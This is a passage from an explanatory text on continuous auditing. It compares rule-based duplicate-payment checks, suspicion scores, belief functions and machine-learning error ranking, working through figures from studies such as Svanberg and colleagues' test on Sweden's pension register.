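Each day's totals feed later forecasts, so an uncorrected fault can cause trouble on the day it occurs and again when it distorts a later forecast. In the earlier example, suppose someone records $400,000 of deliveries that never arrived, so the day's receipts show $850,000 instead of $450,000. Five working days later, the model adds 0.6 times the extra $400,000 to its forecast and predicts payments of $640,000 instead of $400,000.

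If the facility then pays its normal $400,000, the total is $240,000 below the forecast. Under the narrowest range, this raises an anomaly even though nothing is wrong with the payments. Under the widest, the normal day passes, but so would a day on which the facility overpaid by $600,000, because the first fault has raised the upper limit from $800,000 to $1,040,000.

Kogan and colleagues simulated staff investigating anomalies and correcting the errors before the next day's run. Tojiboyev reports that the models with this correction detected problems better than those without it. An advantage of nightly monitoring is that staff can correct errors before they distort later forecasts, whereas an auditor who visits once a year finds them long afterwards.

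The simulation assumed that someone investigated every anomaly within 24 hours, which an overloaded team can't do. With the narrowest range in the example, the department gets about 9.5 false positives a night, or nearly 40 hours of work, and needs five people doing nothing else. With the widest range it gets about 1.4 a night, which one person could clear on an average day. But on roughly one night in 22 there would be four or more, and that person would still be working on them when the next batch arrived.

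Narrow ranges catch more faults, but they also create the backlog that keeps staff from correcting those faults in time. The simulated benefit of correction is therefore best read as an upper limit, which a department will approach only if its ranges are wide enough for staff to keep up.

Reviewers can sometimes miss the 24-hour deadline without harming the forecast. In the equation above, a wrong figure for deliveries doesn't affect the forecast until five working days later, so reviewers who take three days still correct it in time. A model that uses the previous day's figures needs the correction overnight. Reviewers who are almost three months behind, as the four in the duplicate-payment example were after a year, will be too late for either model.

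Correction also depends on reviewers finding the right answer. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew which figure to restore. A real reviewer who closes a faulty total as harmless leaves an error in the data the model learns from, much as a wrongly closed duplicate misleads anyone tuning a rule. A hurried reviewer may also replace a genuine total with the forecast. If the hospital had bought heavily before a flu outbreak, that change would remove data that could have helped the model predict similar purchases.

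Planted errors also probably make the software look better than it would with real ones. Researchers choose their size and timing, while a dishonest employee can split a theft into amounts too small to disturb a daily total. Real errors already in the hospital group's records could have the opposite effect, since a test that recognises only planted errors would count a correctly flagged real one as a false positive. The records also covered only nine months, too short for any model to learn a yearly pattern. A department adopting the method should expect to estimate its own forecast error and set its own ranges, using the hospital group's figures as a guide to the method but not to the results.

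### Turning confirmed anomalies into rules

An anomaly takes longer to investigate than a rule exception, but a confirmed one can reveal something that the department's rules missed. Tojiboyev proposes automatically turning confirmed anomalies into new rules, so that the first layer catches similar faults next time and gives the reviewer a cause to check. An earlier system generated 30 new rules, but only from confirmed faults that its existing rules had already flagged. Tojiboyev doubts that such faults reveal much about risks that the rules don't cover.

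The method uses a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the records at a cut-off, such as overtime pay above a certain amount, until a branch contains mostly errors. The conditions along a branch become a rule that an auditor can read. In Tojiboyev's test on nine months of a US non-profit organisation's payroll, the threshold in one such rule, on large incentive payments, fell from about $14,100 in the third month to $13,225 by the fifth as more data came in.

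Tojiboyev also lets the auditor limit false positives directly by setting the maximum number of sound records a rule may flag for each error. The test used a limit of one sound record per error. This would have ruled out the duplicate-payment rule in the earlier example, which flagged about 22 sound payments for each faulty one. A strict limit therefore keeps the queue short partly by missing faults that resemble ordinary transactions.

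When the new rules ran on the following month's payroll, about 78% of their exceptions were errors, and they caught about 72% of all the errors. The rules caught only a third of the errors in the second month and 27% in the third, because the program had too few examples, but they caught between 68% and 100% from the fourth month on.

The errors were again artificial. Tojiboyev used one algorithm to pick out 268 unusual payslips, sorted them into 20 clusters, and labelled 11 of the clusters as errors. Every error was therefore unusual and close to others like it, which suited the decision tree unusually well. A duplicate of an ordinary payment would not have been among the 268 payslips. Tojiboyev acknowledges that some of the resulting rules may make little sense to an auditor.

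Even if the method works on real faults, reviewers have to investigate enough anomalies to give it confirmed examples. Tojiboyev describes them as having limited hours to divide between rule exceptions and anomalies. Reviewers who spend all their time on rule exceptions may waste it on low-risk items and never learn about new kinds of fault, while those who concentrate on anomalies may neglect risky items that the rules have already flagged.

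Suppose the four reviewers, who have 560 hours a month and are already short of time for the 60-day duplicate rule, also review the anomalies from the widest range in the table. The anomalies take 118 hours a month, in which the team could have cleared 354 of the duplicate rule's exceptions and found about 15 duplicates, worth some $64,000 at $4,180 each. In return, the team has a 50% chance of catching any $400,000 fault that occurs, provided that checking the 50 largest transactions is enough to find it. Reviewing the anomalies therefore recovers more money than reviewing the duplicates only if such faults happen more often than about once every three months.

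## Ranking possible duplicate payments in a US county

Reviewers who are short of time can find more duplicates by opening the most suspicious payments first. In 2020 two accounting researchers, Rozario and Issa, tried this in the internal audit department of a US county, ranking suspected duplicates with weights that experts gave each warning sign. Svanberg and colleagues report that auditors who followed up only 15% of the suspected payments found about four-sevenths of the real duplicates. They also give a figure of three-quarters, which isn't an exact share of seven and so presumably comes from a different count of duplicates.

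Auditors who open a random 15% of the payments can expect to find 15% of the duplicates. Opening the 15% ranked highest found four-sevenths of them, or about 57%, which is about 3.8 times as many, or five times as many on the higher figure.

If "four-sevenths" means four duplicates out of seven, the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A random 15% would contain four or more of the seven only about once in 80 tries. But one more or one fewer duplicate near the top of the list would have changed the share to 71% or 43%, and the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

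Random review is also a weak baseline. Svanberg and colleagues seem to underestimate auditors who scan the transactions by eye when they say that these auditors find errors only at the rate they occur in the data. An auditor who sorts the payments by supplier and amount would surely notice two invoices for $4,180 with almost the same invoice number. The county's ranking may well outperform that auditor too, but probably by a factor of less than 3.8.

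In the earlier example, the 60-day rule raised 2,088 exceptions a month, 90 of them real. If a ranking worked as well there as in the county, the top 15% (313 exceptions) would contain 51 duplicates, or about one in six instead of one in 23. The other 1,775 would contain the remaining 39. If the order below the top 15% is no better than chance, a single reviewer, who can read 420 exceptions a month, would find about 54 duplicates instead of 18. A team of four would find about 81 instead of 72, which is no better than the 82 they could find by reading the 20-day matches first. Ranking therefore helps most when a department can read only a small part of its queue.

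### Why matching on more fields isn't enough

Issa had encountered the problem about ten years earlier in the payment records of a multinational telecommunications company. *Application of Duplicate Records detection Techniques to Duplicate Payments* describes a file of 47,683 records of cheque payments. Matching them on date, amount and supplier name gave more than 24,000 possible duplicates, about half the file. Adding the invoice number as a fourth field cut the count sharply.

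In a separate file of 21,606 payments to other phone carriers, matching on three fields gave 82 possible duplicates when the date field was the payment's effective date and 168 when it was the entry date. The company said most of the candidates it had checked were false positives. Adding the invoice number as a fourth field left no candidates.

A rule that requires invoice numbers to match exactly misses the stationery duplicate, but a rule that ignores them flags the rent payments. Near-matching partly solves this. The Levenshtein distance, for example, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one value into another, so INV-20417 and INV20417 are one change apart. But INV-20417 and INV-20418 are also one change apart, and a supplier might use them for two separate, valid orders.

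A score avoids the choice by keeping both pairs in the queue and letting the invoice number affect only their position.

### Suspicion scores and where the weights come from

*Exceptional exceptions* (Issa, 2013), a doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, describes the general method. Auditors write a list of rules, and experts weight each rule by how risky a violation is. Tojiboyev reports that Issa proposed surveying accounting practitioners to set the weights. The software tests every record against every rule, and a record's suspicion score is the total weight of the rules it violates. Reviewers start with the highest scores. For duplicate payments, Issa builds the score from several criteria for how closely two payments resemble each other, and illustrates the work with data from two businesses.

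Suppose a survey gives a weight of 8 to invoice numbers no more than one character apart, 6 to identical invoice dates, and 3 to invoices that two different clerks entered. The 60-day rule has flagged four pairs of payments:

| Pair of payments | Signs present | Score | Real duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationery invoice, sent by email and by post | Number, date, clerk | 17 | Yes |
| Two weekly milk deliveries, numbered in sequence | Number, clerk | 11 | No |
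| Two months' rent, numbered in sequence | Number | 8 | No |
| Repair bill, paid from the invoice and again from the supplier's monthly statement | Clerk | 3 | Yes |

A reviewer who has time to check only two pairs would find the stationery duplicate but miss the repair bill, because the second clerk entered the statement's number and date. Removing punctuation and then requiring identical numbers would lower the milk pair's score to 3 and the rent pair's to zero. The reviewer would then have an even chance of picking the repair bill as the second pair, but the new rule would no longer match invoice numbers that differ by a mistyped digit.

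The method is simple enough to carry out in a spreadsheet. Lanza's 2015 course for fraud examiners, *Selecting the Best Fraud Sample Using Various Analytic Techniques*, teaches them to run several tests on each transaction, combine the results into a fraud score, and rank transactions, suppliers or employees by that score.

Svanberg and colleagues object that the weights suit only one organisation. For example, one rule adds three points to a pair of invoices if different clerks entered them. At an agency where each clerk looks after particular suppliers, it is unusual for two clerks to enter invoices from the same one. But if four clerks share an inbox and take whatever comes next, different clerks enter three-quarters of all legitimate pairs, and the rule adds three points to most of them. Practitioners answering a general survey can't know which kind of agency they are setting weights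 for.

An organisation can at least test its weights on its own past cases. If identical dates appear in 80% of its confirmed duplicates but only 10% of the pairs it closed as harmless, they deserve a large weight. If different clerks appear in 75% of both groups, that sign should have zero weight. The Texas auditors' 61 confirmed duplicates would be enough for a rough check, but seven would not. Tojiboyev thinks repeated surveys are impractical in a system that runs continuously, so untested weights are likely to stay the same while the business changes.

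### Combining rules with belief functions

Adding up weights can rank payments badly even when the weights are sensible, because three weak signs worth 4 points each outrank a serious one worth 10. Li, Chan and Kogan (2016), in *Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment*, combine the evidence with belief functions instead. *An Introduction to Evidential Reasoning for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Srivastava, 2010) explains belief functions for auditors and others, alongside the more familiar Bayesian use of probability.

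In ordinary probability, a payment with a 0.6 chance of being wrong must have a 0.4 chance of being correct. Belief functions can leave the remaining 0.4 unassigned. This suits audit rules, because a matching invoice number is some evidence of a duplicate, but it would be strange to treat the weakness of that evidence as a reason to think the payment is correct.

Suppose the rule on invoice numbers gives 0.6 belief in an error and the rule on dates gives 0.5, with the rest undecided in both cases. Dempster's rule, the standard way of combining independent evidence, multiplies the parts together:

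| | Dates: error (0.5) | Dates: undecided (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbers: error (0.6)** | 0.30 error | 0.30 error |
| **Numbers: undecided (0.4)** | 0.20 error | 0.20 undecided |

Three of the four cells support an error, and they add up to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is undecided. A quicker way to get 0.8 is to multiply the undecided parts, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and subtract the result from one. Three weak rules with a belief of 0.3 each combine to only 0.66, so they rank below a single rule with a belief of 0.8. Simply adding their beliefs would give 0.9 and rank them above it.

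If every rule can only count against a payment, though, a weighted sum can produce the same ranking. Dempster's rule multiplies the undecided parts, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. An auditor who gave the two rules weights of 0.92 and 0.69 (the negative natural logarithms of 0.4 and 0.5) would therefore rank every payment in the same order. The order depends far more on how people choose the numbers than on the theory they use to combine them.

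Belief functions are more useful when some evidence supports the payment. Suppose the suspicious pair are rent payments, and a lease that requires equal monthly payments gives 0.7 belief that the pair is sound, with 0.3 undecided. This conflicts with the 0.8 belief in an error, and the conflicting part is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Dempster's rule discards this part and scales up the remaining 0.44 to total 1. Belief in an error falls to 0.55, belief that the pair is sound is 0.32, and 0.14 remains undecided. A points system can do something similar by subtracting points. Issa describes a company whose software adds a point each time a test classes two records as duplicates and subtracts one each time a test classes them as different.

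The calculation behind the combined belief of 0.8 ignores the base rate, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the payment is wrong. If only 4.3% of exceptions are real, far fewer than 80% of the payments with this belief may be duplicates. The 0.8 is also too high if the rules overlap. When a supplier sends the same invoice twice, the invoice number and date match for the same reason, and if the date adds no information, belief should stay at 0.6.

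There is little evidence that the method works on real faults. In a doctoral thesis at Rutgers, Li describes a simulated experiment on a belief-function framework, and the results indicated that the framework "has the potential to effectively prioritize exceptions". Svanberg and colleagues describe the 2016 study as using real company data. Both accounts could be right if the experiment put simulated faults into a real company's records, but then the results would depend on how realistic the faults were, as with the planted errors in the hospital group's purchases. Svanberg and colleagues still consider this kind of ranking clearly superior to random sampling, though complex, expensive to set up, and hard to move from one organisation to another.

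### Learning from what reviewers find

Li and colleagues also use auditors' findings to revise the system. One of their techniques, back propagation, is better known for training neural networks. It adjusts each input according to how much it contributed to a wrong answer.

In a simple version, a reviewer opens the payment with a belief of 0.8 and closes it as harmless. The belief should have been zero, so the error was 0.8. The number rule's influence on the result was 0.5, the share that the date rule had left undecided, and the date rule's influence was 0.4, the share that the number rule had left undecided. If the system corrects a tenth of the error at a time, the number rule drops by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, from 0.60 to 0.56, and the date rule drops from 0.50 to about 0.47. The next payment that triggers both rules gets a belief of 0.77.

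Each adjustment is small, which is sensible because one harmless payment is weak evidence. But after a few thousand adjustments, an auditor may find it hard to explain why a rule has the weight it has. Svanberg and colleagues, citing Rozario and Issa, count this as a drawback of the method. Simple weights that auditors choose themselves are easier to interpret, which they give as a possible advantage of the county's approach.

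Li and colleagues' system can also add rules. It passes the confirmed errors to RIPPER, an algorithm that builds a rule by adding conditions one at a time and then removing those that don't help. RIPPER produced the 30 new rules whose value Tojiboyev doubted.

Learning from dispositions has a further problem when reviewers read only the top of the list. The repair bill in the table scored 3, so nobody opened it, and the system has no record that it was a duplicate. If there are several more duplicates like it, the weight on different clerks should perhaps rise, but the only evidence for raising it is in exceptions that nobody has read. Each payment they do read adds evidence about signs that already have high weights.

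A department can correct for this by reviewing a random sample from the bottom of the list, much like the below-threshold testing described earlier. A reviewer would need 33 hours to read 100 of the 1,775 lower-ranked exceptions and would find about two duplicates on average. The department would benefit more from what it learned from those two than from the money it recovered.

### Filters in series, and scores for people

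Other designs add more layers, including one that No, Lee, Huang and Li proposed in 2019 for testing every transaction in an audit instead of a sample. According to *Outlier Detection in Auditing*, by Wei, Cho and colleagues, auditors develop weighted filters from a list of risk factors, and the resulting suspicion scores stand in for their judgement. A second step ranks the exceptions to select the most suspicious. Wei and colleagues add that Freiman, Kim and Vasarhelyi showed in 2022 that full testing of this kind could work on a real company's general ledger, the master record of its accounts.

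A fault that one layer misses never reaches the next. In the running example, the 60-day rule catches 90 of 100 duplicates, and a ranking as good as the county's puts 51 of those 90 in the top 15%. Reviewers who read only that part therefore find 51% of all the duplicates, compared with the 57% that the ranking achieves on its own. A third layer that kept 90% of the duplicates that reached it would leave 46. Each extra layer shortens the queue, but a department that measures each one separately will overestimate how much its system catches.

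Perols and Murthy also use layers, but they rank more than transactions. Because research shows that people are poor at combining many pieces of evidence, they want software to do this before a person looks. A monitoring layer raises exceptions as usual. An aggregation layer then attaches each exception to the objects it concerns, such as the transaction, the control that should have prevented it, the employee who recorded it, or the manager who approved it. In an evaluation layer, several statistical models classify each object, for example as fraudulent or not, and a decision layer combines their classifications into one.

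This could reveal a pattern that no ranking of payments would show. A clerk might have entered one possible duplicate, one invoice just below an approval limit, and one payment to a supplier added the day before. Each exception would score low by itself. Perols and Murthy mention a related scheme in which internal auditors scored restaurants on ten variables from monthly sales reports to decide which to investigate.

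However, counting exceptions by employee can mislead. Suppose one clerk enters 2,000 payments a month and has 42 exceptions, and another enters 200 and has 15. The first clerk has more exceptions, but at the usual rate of about 2%. The second clerk's rate is 7.5%, which is much harder to attribute to chance, though that clerk may simply handle the payments to landlords. Perols and Murthy include gender in a list of possible employee features, but an audit department should leave it out.

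They propose a design, and its models must be trained on past cases with known outcomes. A county with a handful of confirmed duplicates could train only a very poor model on them, and could hardly train one to recognise dishonest staff.

### Faults nobody wrote a rule for

A score can only reflect the signs that auditors thought of. Tojiboyev sorts the reasons rules miss faults into missing data, missing rules, and rules with the wrong thresholds or weights. Any of these could explain why the county's auditors missed three-sevenths of the duplicates. The repair bill in the table is a case of a missing rule. Comparing the descriptions of the work on the two payments would probably expose it, provided that the extract includes them. If it doesn't, changing the weights cannot fix the score.

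Wei and colleagues used outlier detection, which looks for unusual records without rules from auditors, to search for what auditors had overlooked. They worked with a real general ledger and an audit team from one of the world's largest firms. The team rated each outlier as low, medium or high risk, and rated some records higher than expected from their earlier suspicion scores. This is evidence that the scores had missed something, although a high rating is an opinion about risk and does not confirm an error.

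Their other test used an invented ledger from an Ernst & Young teaching case. They planted errors in which every value was within its normal range but the relation between values was wrong. For example, a hospital may often pay food suppliers and often buy from its equipment budget, but almost never pay a food supplier from that budget. Auditors would struggle to write rules for such errors, but the method showed promise in detecting them.

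This approach is poorly suited to finding duplicates. One of the methods, the Local Outlier Factor, gives a high score to a record that has fewer close neighbours than the records around it, but a duplicate payment has a nearly identical neighbour. A department looking for duplicates therefore still needs rules, and the outliers add to the exceptions it already has.

Reviewers sometimes find faults they were not looking for. In the telecommunications company's records, Issa's search for duplicates turned up three commission payments, a type the company did not allow. Staff had meant to choose "check payment" from a menu, and "commission payment" was the next item down. The company removed "commission payment" from the menu. No weight for duplicates would have ranked these payments correctly, and somebody found them only by looking at the results.

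### The exceptions left at the bottom

Svanberg and colleagues' main objection to suspicion scores is that a rule-based system gives auditors no direct control over the number of exceptions. A ranked list solves much of this problem, because a team can stop reading when it runs out of time. But the control is coarse when there are few rules. The three weights in the table allow only eight different totals, so an average of 261 of the 2,088 exceptions would share each score. If 300 exceptions score 11 or more and another 500 tie on 9, a reviewer with time for 420 has to pick 120 of the 500 at random. More rules would break the ties. Machine-learned probabilities would too, and unlike the scores, they would also let the team estimate how many real faults it is leaving unread.

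Whether the unread exceptions are worth opening depends on the value of the duplicates among them. In the example, reading the 1,775 lower-ranked exceptions would take 592 hours and cost about $35,500 at $60 an hour. The 39 duplicates among them would be worth about $163,000 at $4,180 each, far more than the cost of review. At about $930 each, the average value of the duplicates in the Texas sample, they would be worth only $36,000, and the county or agency would barely break even.

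It could also hand them to a recovery firm, which looks for duplicate payments in return for a share of the money it recovers, usually 15% to 50% according to Issa. In *Paying vendors twice is a problem*, the Washington State Auditor's Office points out that there is no up-front cost, and that a firm that finds nothing gives its client some peace of mind. But a firm on commission has an incentive to start with the largest payments and stop when the rest are too small to be worth its time, so a client whose firm finds nothing should ask how far down the list it checked.

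## Choosing how many exceptions to review in Sweden's pension register

The county's ranking depended on weights experts chose. Svanberg and colleagues used software to calculate the weights from errors people had already corrected, and gave each record a probability instead of a points score. They tested this on a register kept by Statens Pensionsverk (SPV), the agency that administers occupational pensions for more than 1.1 million current and former Swedish government employees.

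About 250 employers report to SPV every month on who works for them. When someone leaves, the employer must give the date and one of 20 reasons, because the reason can affect the pension. Some employers don't, and some people stay in the register as employees for years after leaving. SPV usually finds out only when the employer notices.

### Learning from past corrections

A model of this kind trains on labels, which are past cases with known answers. SPV's internal audit expert created the labels with a formula that picked out everyone whose termination date was added or removed retroactively. The formula excluded jobs of less than 20% of full time and counted a job as over only after a gap of at least 30 days. Of the 131,039 people in the data, 6,538 (5%) had such a correction. The study treated these records as errors and all others as correct.

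The model also used more than 130 indicators for each person, such as salary, type of contract and reasons for absence. Its algorithm, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, and each new tree is built to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. Together, the trees give a probability that the record is an error.

Svanberg and colleagues tested the model with tenfold cross-validation. They split the people into ten groups with equal shares of errors, trained the model on nine groups and used it to predict the tenth, repeating this until they had tested every group once. Each prediction therefore came from a model that had not been trained on that record.

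### From probabilities to a queue

Reviewers can now set the length of the queue by choosing the lowest probability that makes a record an exception. The study reports precision and recall for nine of these thresholds, six of which appear below. Recall times 6,538, the total number of errors, gives the number of errors found, and dividing that by precision gives the number of exceptions. At a threshold of 0.10, for example, 0.70 × 6,538 is about 4,577 errors, and 4,577 / 0.26 is about 17,600 exceptions.

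| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Exceptions | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.70 | about 17,600 | 4,577 | 1,961 |
| 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.62 | about 13,080 | 4,054 | 2,484 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | about 9,260 | 3,334 | 3,204 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | about 4,870 | 2,288 | 4,250 |
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.26 | about 2,880 | 1,700 | 4,838 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1,612 | 1,177 | 5,361 |

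Recomputing the counts this way is safer because some of the other published figures are wrong. For the 0.10 threshold, the study reports an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.28, but its own formula gives 0.38. It reports an accuracy of 0.96, but the counts imply 0.89. One table labels the correct records "positives", although the method defines errors as the positives. At the 0.50 threshold, 73% of the exceptions are errors and the model finds only 18% of all errors, but the text describes this threshold as identifying 73% of errors.

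If each exception takes 20 minutes, the four reviewers from the earlier example could clear the 0.50 list in just under a month. The 0.25 list would take them nearly three months, and the 0.10 list more than ten. The ranking is useful, since the 1,612 records on the 0.50 list contain 1,177 errors, while the same number picked at random would contain about 80. But the list is this short because the department has accepted 5,361 missed errors, more than four for each one it finds.

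A department can set the threshold so that it opens a record only if the probability of an error, multiplied by the value of correcting it, exceeds the cost of the review. At $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20, so the threshold would be 0.25 if correcting an error is worth $80 and 0.10 if it is worth $200. Svanberg and colleagues describe the same ideal but had no such values for SPV.

This calculation only works if the probabilities are accurate. Among records scored between 0.20 and 0.25, for example, between 20% and 25% should be errors. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table gives a rough check. About 12% of the records scored between 0.10 and 0.15 were errors, 19% of those between 0.15 and 0.20, and 24% of those between 0.20 and 0.25. All three shares fall within their expected ranges, although rounding in the published figures makes them uncertain by a few points. This agreement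 is probably the best evidence for the method.

Even with a fixed threshold, the number of exceptions still varies with the number of people reported. Employers reported on more than 280,000 people to SPV in the second quarter of 2022. If the model flagged them at the same rate, a threshold of 0.50 would produce about 3,440 exceptions instead of 1,612. A team that can review only 1,612 should take the cases with the highest probabilities and let the threshold vary.

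### Errors that nobody had found

The 6,538 labels cover only errors that someone had noticed and corrected, and Svanberg and colleagues think these are most likely a fraction of the total. The model's precision and recall therefore measure how well it finds these known errors.

Suppose the register contains another 6,538 errors that nobody has corrected, and that 100 of them are among the 435 false positives on the 0.50 list. The true precision would be 79% rather than the published 73%, but the true recall would be just under 10% rather than 18%. Nobody can tell how close this is to the truth without opening records that the model did not flag and employers did not correct.

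Tax authorities have a similar difficulty, because they learn whether a return is accurate only if they audit it. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, call this the selective labels problem. They developed a method for handling it using the tax returns of Italian sole proprietors, and found that choosing audits better could raise substantially more revenue.

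The bias could be serious in SPV's case because employers find most of the errors. An employer that checks its old reports carefully will have many corrections, and one that never checks will have none. A model trained on these labels could therefore give low probabilities to the records of the most careless employers.

SPV could estimate how many of the 124,501 records labelled correct are wrong by checking a random 500 of them. Finding five errors would suggest about 1,250 in total, and finding none would make it unlikely that there were more than about 750. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 167 hours, and probably more, since someone would have to ask employers whether the people in the records still work for them.

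### Records from every year at once

Cross-validation shuffles the records, so the model may have trained on corrections made after the records it was predicting. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge treating the whole register as if it had arrived at once, and argue that this resembles an audit at the end of a financial year, when all the data are available. That seems fair for a single clean-up of the register, but continuous monitoring has to predict next month's errors from earlier ones, and employers change payroll systems and staff in between.

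The labels also arrive late. If an employer takes three years to notice that it never reported a departure, the record is labelled correct for those three years. Recent records therefore appear to have fewer errors than they do, and a model retrained every month will learn to treat recent errors of this kind as normal.

A more realistic test would train the model on the corrections known by the end of one year, score the register as it stood then, and count how many flagged records were corrected over the next two years. In Tojiboyev's payroll test, the model did train on earlier months and predict the following one, but the errors were artificial.

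### What goes into a single score

A probability of 0.60 doesn't show a reviewer where to look, so Svanberg and colleagues add SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a prediction among the variables that produced it.

Suppose the average record has a 5% probability of being an error, and a particular record has 30%, in a simplified model that uses only the employer and the salary. Knowing only the employer would raise the probability to 15%, and knowing only the salary would raise it to 10%. If the employer comes first, it adds 10 points and the salary adds 15. If the salary comes first, it adds 5 points and the employer adds 20. SHAP averages each variable's contribution over the two orders, so the employer gets 15 points and the salary 10, which together account for the 25-point difference. With 130 variables there are far too many orders to try one by one, but fast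 methods exist for models built from trees, which is one reason the study used XGBoost.

In the register, high salaries and working for one particular authority raised the probability of an error, while working for another authority lowered it. Svanberg and colleagues take the second authority's low scores as a sign of reliable reporting, but they could equally mean that the authority rarely looks for its own mistakes. SHAP shows how the model reached its score, even if biased labels have biased that score.

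Svanberg and colleagues also expect experienced auditors to judge how serious an exception is from its SHAP plot. They don't test this with auditors, and it seems optimistic, since an auditor can't tell much about what went wrong from a high salary and a certain employer. The plots may be more useful for groups of exceptions. If the same authority accounts for most of the score in 300 exceptions, one phone call could reveal a fault in its payroll system and avoid 300 separate reviews.

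### Why the method does not carry over to fraud

Svanberg and colleagues recommend the method only for organisations with at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against it when the rate is below 0.5%. They also want stable business processes and a systematic record of past corrections. SPV had more than six times the minimum number of errors and five times the minimum rate.

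Fraud is far below both limits. At the reported rate of less than 0.01%, a register of 131,039 people would contain at most 13 frauds. An organisation would need at least 10 million records to have 1,000 frauds, and it would need to have caught them all.

The low rate of fraud would be a problem even with enough labels. At the 0.50 threshold, the pension model flagged 18% of the errors and 0.35% of the correct records. If one record in 10,000 were fraudulent, a fraud model with the same rates would raise about 195 exceptions for each fraud it caught.

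The same limits count against Svanberg and colleagues' claim that thresholding would clearly have served the US county better than expert weights. They report that only seven of the county's 6,980 suspected payments (0.1%) were real duplicates, so a tenfold test would leave at least three of the ten groups with none.

Some organisations could still train a model to find duplicate payments. In the earlier example, 0.1% of all payments were faulty, compared with 4.3% of the exceptions from the 60-day rule. A model trained on those exceptions would meet the 1% limit, and at about 72 confirmed duplicates a month it would have 1,000 labels after 14 months. Svanberg and colleagues mention this kind of combination, in which rules filter first and machine learning ranks what is left. The model would learn only from duplicates that the rule caught.

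### Whether rules can control volume

Svanberg and colleagues contrast adjusting rules by trial and error with using a model's precision-recall curve, which shows the trade-off at every threshold in advance.

This overstates the difference between rules and models. A department can run its duplicate rule on last year's payments with windows of 10, 20, 30 and 60 days and count the exceptions before it changes anything. The precision-recall curve also comes from running the model on past records. Both forecasts will be wrong if next year's payments are different. The study also describes the belief-function method, which is built on rules, as setting a threshold on its scores.

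The argument is stronger when many rules interact. Four rules with five possible settings each give 625 combinations to compare, while a single probability has one setting to adjust.

The study doesn't show how large this advantage is, because it compares the model with random selection and not with rules written for the same register. Svanberg and colleagues accept that rules remain suitable when there are fewer than 500 exceptions, the patterns are simple, or regulations require explicit criteria. A good comparison would be to give SPV's expert a week to write rules for missing terminations, then count the errors in the first 1,612 exceptions from each method.

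### Asking reviewers about the doubtful cases

SPV could use thousands of existing corrections as labels, but most departments have to create labels by reviewing exceptions, which takes time. Active learning is meant to make better use of that time by selecting the cases with the least certain predictions for review. Reviewing a record with an error probability of 0.95 will probably find an error but improve the model little, while reviewing one near 0.50 will improve it more.

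*How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, by Jans and Hosseinpour, applies the idea to business processes. Process mining uses an event log, which records each step's activity, the case it belongs to and its time, to reconstruct how work was actually done. In their example, a normal purchase has six steps: someone creates an order, signs it and releases it, the goods arrive, the invoice arrives, and the company pays. Software compares every purchase with this sequence and lists the deviations.

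You often can't tell from the sequence of steps alone whether a deviation matters. Two of the example's ten orders skip exactly the same steps, including the signature, but one is worth 135 and the other 2,090. If the company doesn't require signatures on orders below 200, the missing signature is harmless on the first order but may not be on the second.

In the proposed framework, an auditor labels a sample of deviations as acceptable or unacceptable and leaves the doubtful ones unlabelled. A classifier trained on the sample sorts the remaining deviations into acceptable, unacceptable and uncertain. For each uncertain deviation, the software adds details such as the value and the supplier, and the auditor suggests a rule that would justify it. For example, a small order passes a rule that accepts values under 200. A large order fails that rule, and the auditor may suggest another, such as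 that trusted suppliers need no signature. The final classification is added to the classifier's training data, which should make the uncertain group smaller over time.

One judgment can then settle many cases. Suppose 3,000 orders lack a signature and 2,700 of them are below 200. At 20 minutes per review, the rule on small orders would save 900 hours. It would also clear an employee who split a 2,090 order into eleven orders of 190. A mistake in the rule therefore has a much larger effect than a mistake in one review.

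Defining the uncertain group also requires a threshold. If the group is too wide, the auditor gets too many cases, and if it is too narrow, the classifier decides doubtful cases without review. A department would also have to divide its review hours, because the reviews that improve the classifier most are often not the ones that find the most errors.

Jans and Hosseinpour propose a design but report no experiment. Later work has mostly studied how auditors judge deviations and control deficiencies. In *Auditors' Categorization of Process Deviations* (Hosseinpour and Jans, 2024), experienced auditors sorted 62 deviations into missing, reordered and duplicated activities. Software could use such categories to group similar deviations, much as the Siemens pilot grouped its alarms. *Auditors' Risk Perception of Process Control Deficiencies* (Laghmouch, Lizin and colleagues, 2024) used a discrete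 choice experiment, which infers people's priorities from their choices between described alternatives. This could help to put the riskiest deficiencies first, though it measures auditors' concerns rather than which deficiencies cause losses.

In *Towards Full Population Testing in Auditing*, Laghmouch, Depaire and Jans (2024) examine how many deviations auditors need to label. Svanberg and colleagues suggest that process mining can limit alerts by concentrating on controls, but know of no evidence that it solves exception overload. In *Categorizing Identified Deviations for Auditing*, Hosseinpour and Jans report that current techniques for comparing real processes with prescribed ones return too many deviations for an auditor to inspect.

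### Learning from records nobody opened

The pension study treats every uncorrected record as sound, and Tojiboyev's rule-learning method does the same with every payslip that isn't an outlier, even though no one has checked them. Semi-supervised learning instead treats unchecked records as unknown and uses their similarity to checked ones.

Suppose 50 payslips have similar, rather large incentive payments. Three stand out enough for reviewers to open them, and all three are wrong. If the other 47 count as sound, there are about 16 sound payslips for every error, so Tojiboyev's limit of one sound record per error would prevent any rule for these payments. A semi-supervised method could classify the 47 as probably wrong too, because they resemble the three, and create the rule.

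Tojiboyev and Kogan, in *Semisupervised Rule Induction for Multiperiod Audit Analytics*, tested this approach on payroll data with planted errors. They report that it detected a greater share of the errors than existing methods within the same audit budget. As in Tojiboyev's earlier payroll test, the results may overstate how well the method works if the planted errors closely resemble one another.

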